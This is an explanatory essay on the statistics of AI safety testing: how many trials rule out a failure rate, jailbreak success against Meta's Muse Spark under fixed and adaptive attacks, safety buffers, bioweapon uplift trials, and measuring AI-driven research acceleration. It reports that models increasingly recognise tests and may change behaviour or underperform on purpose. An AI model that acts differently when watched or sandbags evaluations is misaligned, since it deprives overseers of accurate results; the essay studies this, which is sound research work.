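If a model refuses 59 restricted questions in a row, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that it answers fewer than 1 in 20. If it answers one question, the tester needs 93 in total to reach the same conclusion. A good model can still fail a short test. One that answers only 1 in 100 restricted questions, a fifth of the limit, has a 45 percent chance of answering at least one of the 59. A company that wants to pass reliably needs a much longer test or a much better model.

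The rule of three is a shortcut for low failure rates. If nothing goes wrong in n trials, the highest failure rate compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3/n. It works because, for a failure rate p, setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 gives n × p close to 3. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. Automated testing makes 3,000 trials practical, but three million would require that many different and realistic dangerous requests, and a reliable way to mark the answers.

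It also takes many trials to show that a score near a limit is really below it. For models that reach certain capabilities, Meta gives 50 percent as an example of the highest acceptable score on a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents. The first Muse Spark, to which this limit may or may not have applied, scored 47.7 percent. It would take around 1,800 independent trials for a 95 percent interval around that score to exclude 50 percent. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.1 percent on the same test, so a small sample would be enough to show that it was below the limit.

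### Attackers who search for weak points

These calculations assume that the test questions are a random sample of the requests the safeguards will face. That is roughly true for requests from ordinary users, but attackers look for the rare request that works. A filter might stop 999,999 of every million phrasings and still offer little protection if people can find the remaining one in an afternoon.

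Retrying alone can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success, and the formula for pass@10 applies here too. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 299. Meta's example of an acceptable result for biological weapons questions is at least 80 percent safe responses to direct requests and at least 40 percent under each of a set of standard attacks. If only 40 percent of responses are safe, someone who makes three independent attempts has a 94 percent chance of getting an unsafe answer at least once.

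Meta's results are much better than that minimum. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got through in Meta's July tests. The comparison models are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Type of request | Muse Spark 1.1 | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, asked directly | 2.3% | 5.1 to 42.3% |
| Biological weapons, under standard attacks | 3.2% | 3.8 to 35.0% |
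| Chemical weapons, under standard attacks | 0.6% | 1.9 to 2.7% |
| Misuse of cyber knowledge | 2.8% | 31.6 to 42.5% |
| General harmful requests | 0.5% | 0.5 to 51.0% |

Meta trained its model to follow Meta's definition of a harmful request and then scored every company's model on tests it had chosen, so the comparison probably favours Meta. Oddly, all three comparison models refused biological weapons questions more often under standard attacks than when asked directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, refused 65 percent under attack and 58 percent without it. The standard attacks are fixed templates, and they seem to have made the requests look more suspicious. Good results against them are therefore weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who adapts.

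Tests with adaptive attackers give worse results. In April, Meta had other AI models attack the first Muse Spark over several turns of conversation, adjusting their approach as they went. The attacks succeeded 44.6 percent of the time. The deployed version of the same model had refused more than 90 percent of biological weapons questions under every fixed attack. The two tests cover different subjects, so adaptation doesn't explain the whole gap, but the attacker's strength clearly matters. In July, Meta reported a success rate of 25.2 percent against the same Muse Spark on a test of the same name, and the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.7 to 51.0 percent. Since both rates fell, the attacks had probably changed more than the models.

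A more useful measure is the effort an attacker needs, because a company can raise it by limiting attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and each failure has a 10 percent chance of getting the user banned. The chance of succeeding before being banned is then:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 9 percent

Without the bans, a persistent attacker would eventually succeed. Meta monitors for persistent misuse but doesn't publish the details, since they would help people avoid detection. A banned attacker can open new accounts, and someone who has downloaded a model's weights can't be banned. Meta acknowledges that attacks that adapt, or that work on almost any request, are an unsolved problem for the whole industry.

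### How tests underestimate a model

Random error can make a score too high or too low, but several other problems mostly make it too low, which is the more dangerous error in a rule-out test.

Testers may not get a model's best performance. One of the simplest ways to improve it is to let the model work for longer. Meta recalculated its Cybench results as if it had stopped the models after fewer tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 35 percent of the puzzles with about 10,000 tokens per attempt and 93 percent with about a million. At the lower limit it did worse than the older Muse Spark, which solved 43 percent, because the new model spends more time reasoning before it acts. A tester who used only the lower limit would have wrongly concluded that the new model was less dangerous.

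Other choices have smaller effects. When Meta allowed only one submitted answer per attempt, instead of up to 100, the first Muse Spark's Cybench score fell by 5.6 points. Meta also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on CyberGym with its own software and got 72.2 percent, compared with Anthropic's reported 66.6 percent. Part of that difference may be chance, but outsiders can sometimes get more out of a model than its developer does. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows for this, except in automated AI research, where Google doesn't expect anyone else to try harder than it does.

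A score can also go out of date after release, when someone connects the model to better tools or finds a better way to organise its work. When Meta gave Muse Spark longer reasoning and a way to coordinate several copies of itself, it repeated the most relevant tests, according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*. A company can retest after making such a change itself, but it can't when a customer builds the new tools, and if the weights are downloadable it may never learn of them.

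Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and this is the hardest problem to measure. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI, found that the first Muse Spark recognised tests at the highest rate it had seen in any model. Meta then checked 20 evaluations and found evidence that this had affected the model's behaviour in three. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to release, and most of them came from outside Meta and used publicly available material. On Meta's own tests of dangerous capabilities, the model almost never mentioned that it might be in a test, and Meta found insufficient evidence that it was underperforming on purpose.

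These findings are moderately reassuring. The sample is small, since three out of 20 gives a 95 percent interval from 5 to 36 percent, and counting the times a model mentions a test misses cases where it notices the test but doesn't mention it. Meta accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make a whole set of results look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out. The relevant abilities are also improving. On a test of how well models understand their own situation, the score rose from 29 percent for Meta's first Muse Spark to 55 percent for version 1.1.

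Developers can reduce these problems but not eliminate them. Meta tests its models without safeguards, gives them generous budgets, and reads the transcripts for mistakes that would be easy to fix. It also withholds some tests from the teams that train the models, which mainly prevents inflated scores but also makes the tests harder for a model to recognise.

### Safety buffers

The usual remedy for underestimation is a safety buffer, a gap between the score that triggers a response and the score at which the model would be dangerous. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, explains that developers need this buffer because they can't test constantly, and that they usually measure it in months or in the computing power used for training.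 *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* suggests a simpler margin, such as setting the limit halfway to the level of a human expert.

A developer could instead calculate the size of the buffer from the errors it has to cover. In this invented example, a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 75 percent of a certain kind of task. The calculation is easiest with odds, the ratio of successes to failures, because percentages can't rise above 100. A 75 percent success rate is odds of 3 to 1.

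| What the buffer has to cover | Highest score that is still safe |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the danger level itself | 75% |
| Users with better tools multiply the odds by 1.5 | 67% |
| Progress doubles the odds before the next test | 50% |
| Sampling error in a test with 40 tasks | 33% (13 tasks) |

The developer would have to act when the model solved 14 of the 40 tasks, even though the danger level corresponds to 30. Most of the gap comes from assumptions about users' tools and future progress, which have to come from outside the test.

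The assumed rate of progress may be too low. In the ten weeks between Meta's two reports, the odds that its latest model would solve a Cybench puzzle on a single attempt rose sevenfold, from about 1.9 to 13. At that pace, a developer that tested every ten weeks would have to lower a 75 percent limit to 30 percent to allow for progress alone. It could instead test more often, which would reduce the buffer it needed. Google plans to do this if its models improve faster than expected.

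A large buffer makes a company apply safeguards to models that don't need them, which slows down legitimate users and gives the company a reason to shrink the buffer later. Google's framework allows the company to move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That may be reasonable when the original threshold was badly placed, but it reopens the debate that a limit set in advance is supposed to settle.

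Buffers also work less well as models improve. *Safety Cases* (2024) argued that a developer can defend a model as too weak to cause a catastrophe only if the margin is large, because later tools might give the model abilities that nobody tested. The margin was very large for GPT-2, from 2019. It has disappeared on Cybench, where the leading models solve nearly everything. The ten network attacks still leave some margin, but GPT-5.5 already completes them in 26 percent of attempts.

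## Trials of how much a model helps people

An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with the model and without it. Unlike a test of the model alone, it accounts for mistakes the user may make, such as asking the wrong question, failing to notice a bad answer or following good instructions badly.

Most biological thresholds depend on this kind of comparison. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the thresholds of six member companies and finds that they differ only slightly. Each is based on whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The Forum doesn't specify how much uplift counts as significant. It advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence, because no single test is likely to be conclusive. It also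 advises them to use the threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards, since information alone doesn't give anyone a laboratory or dangerous materials.

### How a trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers in a threat scenario, such as students who have taken some biology but have little laboratory experience. They randomly assign each person to one of two groups and give both groups the same task. The control group can use the internet, usually with AI tools blocked, and the other group can also use the model. Ideally, judges who don't know which group produced each result then mark the results against a standard set in advance.

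Because access to the model is random, the groups should be similar in talent and motivation, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model. But participants always know whether they have the model, so their expectations of AI may affect how they work.

In the risk models described earlier, experts had to guess how much a model with a given test score would raise an attacker's chance of success. A trial measures that increase directly, at least for the people and task involved. Few developers had run one by July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven AI companies and listed only one trial, by Anthropic.

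### Trials with written plans

As part of Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The control group averaged 25 percent (±13) and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent (±13), an uplift of 2.53 times. For Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, the uplift was 1.70 times. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. The Opus 4 result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the danger,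 and this contributed to its decision to add safeguards in 2025.

The statistics support that caution. The averages are most precise if ±13 describes the spread between individuals. Even on that reading, and assuming nine people in each group, a 95 percent interval for the uplift runs from about 1.7 to 3.6, so the true figure could easily have been above 2.8.

No model could have reached the higher limit, fivefold uplift, because the control group scored 25 percent and a perfect score would have been only four times as high. Any limit stated as a ratio has this problem when the control group does fairly well. Anthropic's alternative limit, a raw uplift of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means the difference between the two scores, since that difference could be at most 0.75.

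For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran a trial in which PhD-level experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic registered two warning levels in advance, an uplift above 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18. The experts with the model averaged 5.8 critical failures and scored 66.8 percent, compared with 34 percent for the control group, and their uplift was 1.97. If the control group had scored 33 percent, the uplift would have been above 2.

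Anthropic has since repeated the virology trial with newer models. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of one of its system cards (the reports it publishes about its models), people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. That would have crossed the second warning level for Opus 4.5, if the trials were marked the same way, but nobody produced a complete protocol. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, and those using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be less capable than Opus 4.5, so much of the difference may be chance.

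In Amazon's much larger trial, 527 people wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). One group planned without the model, another planned with it, and a third planned without it and revised their plans with it the next day. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the marking scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans.

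Each biology group had 45 to 49 people, and the model gave no material uplift in biology, although reviewers rated its instruction as expert-level in 19 percent of cases. Only the radiological plans met the standard for material uplift. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the limits in follow-up tests. Requiring both kinds of improvement reduces false alarms but makes real help easier to miss, because a model that was very good at writing plans from scratch but poor at revising them would not count as giving material uplift.

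The largest uplift comes from biology problems that people can solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of such problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts working without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so a benchmark of the models alone would have overstated what these novices could achieve with them.

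### Trials in the laboratory

A written answer can't show whether its author could do the work by hand. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, tested hands-on work with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience. The task was a common, harmless procedure with bacteria. Three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Even if ChatGPT made no difference, about a quarter of trials this size would show a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes the result harder to interpret.

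*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks ranged from measuring liquids to producing a harmless virus, and together represented the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. About half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

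The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have reduced people's chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The AI group did better on most other measures. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). They hadn't planned this analysis before the trial,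 so it is weaker evidence than a registered measure, but it uses far more of the data.

Participants with access to the models rated them less helpful in the eighth week than in the second, and both groups found YouTube more useful than any single model. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not know enough to notice these errors.

Zhang and colleagues' result was very different, even though both trials used models from about the same time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The two uplift figures don't show how much more, because one measures accurate answers and the other measures completed tasks. Anthropic's limit of 2.8 is probably better suited to laboratory results, because the company considered written plans a much weaker stand-in for a real attack.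 Hong and colleagues' upper estimate of 2.62 is just below that limit, but it applies only to mid-2025 models and to people with four hours of training in using them.

### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

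The number of people needed in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from p₁ to p₂ is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level and to 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a rise from 5 to 10 percent:

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 = about 430

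| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5% | 1,470 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 20% | 70 |
| 40% | 80% | 20 |

A trial with 430 people per group would be more than five times as large as Hong and colleagues' trial. Testing the limit in the earlier worked example, where a model may multiply attackers' chance of success by no more than 1.5, would require nearly 3,000 people in total if the starting success rate were 5 percent.

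Showing that a model doesn't help takes even more people. Suppose 5 percent of people succeed with or without it. To have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate with 95 percent confidence, a trial would need about 620 people per group. A small trial that finds no significant difference is therefore very weak evidence of safety.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small planning trial that compared Reflection's Beam model with Kimi K3, another company's model. Reflection acknowledges that the study was not statistically significant and that one result was a significant outlier, but still concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. A small comparison between two models can't establish that, because both might help novices.

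### How a trial differs from an attack

The harmless tasks in these trials leave out parts of the real work. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and didn't require them to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. A trial also covers only one or a few routes to an attack. One of the 16 researchers interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

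The participants also differ from attackers. In its 2024 threshold, Anthropic assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to work. Hong and colleagues' participants had at most 156 hours, and the people in Anthropic's first planning trial had two days. Attackers may also be more persistent than paid volunteers and better at using AI. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. But volunteers don't have to hide from the police or buy materials without attracting attention, so trials don't necessarily underestimate the danger overall.

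Anthropic turned the safeguards off in its trial to find out how much help a model could give someone who had got past them, as did Hong and colleagues. A trial with safeguards on measures the help ordinary users can get from the released product, but a skilled attacker might get more. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

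Choosing a comparison group is becoming harder as AI spreads into search engines and other everyday tools. Four members of Hong and colleagues' control group admitted to using AI occasionally, even though the researchers had blocked it on the study's devices. Such cheating makes the measured uplift too small, though excluding these four people didn't change the study's conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a baseline from a fixed year may become too inflexible. Such a baseline is also hard to reproduce, because a control group today can't search the internet as it was in 2021, the baseline year in OpenAI's threshold.

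### Trials overtaken by new models

Hong and colleagues' trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. The researchers added GPT-5 during the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended, so the results cover a changing mix of models. They published in February 2026, six months after the last session, by which time Claude Opus 4.5 was available.

Anthropic (2026) named this delay as a reason for rewriting its policy. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but found the results still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

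The delay matters more when a trial finds little uplift, because that finding goes out of date as soon as a much better model appears. If a trial finds large uplift, newer models probably help at least as much, so the finding remains a reason to act. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A trial of novices using mid-2025 models can't confirm or refute that judgment.

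### Proposed improvements

Some of the researchers that Paskov and colleagues interviewed want organisations to build a shared library of standard tasks and agree on what control groups may use. This would make results comparable between companies, which they currently aren't, and spare each team from designing its own trial, but it wouldn't make the tasks more realistic. The more widely people use a task, the more likely its solution is to appear online or in a model's training data. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a few participants found some of the test questions online.

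Registering a cut-off before the trial stops companies from moving it afterwards, but doesn't help them choose it. A narrow pass, such as Anthropic's result of 1.97 against a cut-off of 2, can be weak evidence that the true effect is below the cut-off, so companies should also register what they will do if the confidence interval includes the cut-off.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines for these trials, including keeping the model version fixed throughout and using a significance level of 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent for new claims. Fixing the version makes it clear which model the result describes, though the result will still become outdated. At the stricter significance level, detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent would take about 730 people per group instead of about 430. The stricter level makes sense for scientific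 claims, where a false discovery is a serious error. For a safety threshold, missing a real danger is usually worse than a false alarm, and the stricter level makes a miss more likely unless the trial is also larger.

Companies could also keep a standing panel of people to take part in trials. Recruitment is slow, and Amazon invited more than 7,000 people to get its 527 participants. With a panel, a trial could start as soon as a model was ready, and researchers could compare the same people's work with and without AI. But the panel's members would learn about biology and AI from each trial and eventually stop being novices, so the company would have to keep replacing them. A panel also wouldn't shorten an eight-week laboratory trial.

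Trials of single steps would save more time. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure so that people can attempt each step even if they failed the one before. More people succeed at a single step than at a whole procedure, so a large effect is easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 40 to 80 percent, for example, takes only about 20 people per group. The method works less well if the model helps a little at every step. Suppose the model raises the chance of success at each of five steps from 60 to 70 percent. The chance of completing all five steps roughly doubles, from 8 to 17 percent, but detecting the change at any one step would take about 350 people per group. Researchers would also need a risk model to combine the results from the steps.

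Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that these trials should aim for statistical significance, because people and conditions vary too much. They would rather record in detail where participants fail and how the model helps them. A developer could learn from such records which kinds of help to block, but wouldn't get a figure to compare with a numerical threshold.

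## Observing effects in the world

Tests and trials estimate the effects a model might have. Some thresholds instead refer to an effect that developers can look for in ordinary use, where the users, tools and obstacles are all real. The main example is the speed of AI research. Anthropic singles out AI research partly because faster progress there could make every other dangerous capability develop very quickly.

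### Twofold and fivefold limits

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers both models that could replace its whole research staff and a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. To count as a dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest earlier rate sustained over at least three model generations without such help. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

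Progress in AI multiplies from year to year, so doubling its rate means fitting two years of multiplication into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold effective scale-up

doubled year: 9 × 9 = 81-fold effective scale-up

An 18-fold year would be only about 1.3 times as fast as normal (log 18 ÷ log 9 = 1.32).

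If computing power still grows only threefold in the doubled year, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this implies for researchers. Cotra assumes that their labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

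With the same computing power, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner. A company whose researchers had become twice as productive would therefore be well short of Anthropic's limit.

Anthropic has changed the baseline for this threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February 2026 test was whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. The same revision dropped a lower threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic now says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

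OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its High level for self-improvement at help equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. One way to reach its Critical level is for a generation's worth of progress to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is an advance like the one from o1 to o3 in about four weeks. In Anthropic's example, a year at five times the normal rate would bring a 59,049-fold scale-up (9⁵). The two companies measure progress differently, so the conversion is rough, but OpenAI's limit is clearly much higher than Anthropic's. After three months at five times the normal rate, OpenAI would already have made 15 months of normal progress.

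### Measurements at Anthropic and Google

METR spent 11 weeks in autumn 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can check only part of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the team found most informative.

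The checkable part of the threshold uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, the score rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes Anthropic's limit of 2, so the index doesn't show whether the pace has doubled.

An earlier estimate was just as close. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report for August described a marked speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

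In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily even though AI wrote most of its production code, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains in an interview published on 29 November.

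Both statements could be true. AI may have become more useful in the weeks between them, or it may contribute a lot to each new model without making progress faster than before. An index is better evidence of speed than a remark in an interview, but Google's published finding only covers the period up to October.

### Choosing an index

A capability index has no natural unit, so nobody can show that going from 140 to 150 points is as much progress as going from 150 to 160. A claim such as "twice as fast" therefore depends partly on how the index spaces easy and hard tasks. When METR varied its assumption about this spacing, the estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

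Pretraining loss suggests a much larger change, at least at OpenAI. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers often express loss as perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

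That doesn't mean OpenAI's research has sped up sevenfold, because a given fall in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability. The test text also comes from OpenAI's code, so a model trained on more code of that kind could predict it better without improving much at anything else.

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and use tools. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. An index based only on loss would show almost no progress between them.

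Comparing companies by loss is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 130. If one company divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.65. Measuring loss per character of the same text would remove this difference.

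Benchmarks also stop tracking progress over time, as Meta's hacking puzzles did. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A rule based on scores that have levelled off will miss any further acceleration.

### The pace without AI

Anthropic's rule also requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without much help from AI. The company can base this on its past rate of progress, but the estimate depends on which years it chooses. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. Using the fastest sustained rate as a second baseline guards against this, but only if that rate came before AI began to contribute much.

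Researchers can compare single tasks done with and without AI, though they can't run a second copy of a company without it. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned experienced software developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent interval 2 to 39 percent), according to METR's (2026) update on the trial. The developers overestimated AI's benefit by 40 percentage points on average, according to a later survey report (METR, 2026), so they evidently thought it had saved them about a fifth of their time.

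The slowdown finding is out of date. METR's follow-up found some evidence that AI now speeds developers up. METR thinks a speedup is likely but considers the data very weak evidence of its size. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. Developers who depend most on AI have the most reason to refuse a study that takes it away for some tasks. If they stay out, the trial will underestimate the benefit, and this problem will get worse as the tools improve.

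The gap between felt and measured speed is still a good reason to distrust staff surveys. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

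In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Brinsa contrasts this with METR's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled, and notes that the two figures measure different things. Cotra thinks they are surprisingly consistent, since doubling the pace of progress might take about ten times as much labour. Their agreement is weak support for either figure, because the staff's comes from emoji votes and METR's from a very simple model.

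A large speed-up in one activity can have a modest effect on the whole. If coding takes 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the researcher's total speed becomes:

1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 10) = 1.56 times as fast

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The same caution applies here, because although more code may allow more experiments, researchers still have to wait for training runs, and many experiments lead nowhere.

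### AI's share of the acceleration

Even if progress has clearly doubled, automation may not be the cause. Suppose the effective scale-up rises from 9-fold to 81-fold a year, and the growth in computing power rises from threefold to sixfold. The yearly improvement in algorithms must then have risen from threefold to 13.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, computing power accounts for 32 percent of the acceleration (log 2 ÷ log 9) and algorithms for the other 68 percent.

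Outsiders can't do this calculation reliably because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people often overestimate the computing power used for the company's models. He also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train. An outsider who overestimates computing power could credit it with progress that came from better algorithms. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

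People improve algorithms too, so AI wouldn't account for all of the 68 percent in the example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models were trained and used in a new way, which could have sped up progress without any automation of research.

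METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. If the pace has exactly doubled, that estimate implies that without AI it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. The 80 percent is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

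Anthropic's rule doesn't require an exact share. It only has to be plausible that automation contributed substantially. This is a sensible standard for a warning, because proving the cause first might take several model generations.

### The delay before a trend shows

One impressive model isn't enough to show that AI progress has accelerated. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the estimated acceleration depended heavily on which model marked the start of the faster period. It was 1.86 times with Claude Opus 4.5 as the start and 4.28 times with the next model, Opus 4.6. The later Opus 4.7 was close to the old, slower trend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that it was too early to tell, partly because Mythos might reflect an unusually large increase in computing power that the company couldn't sustain.

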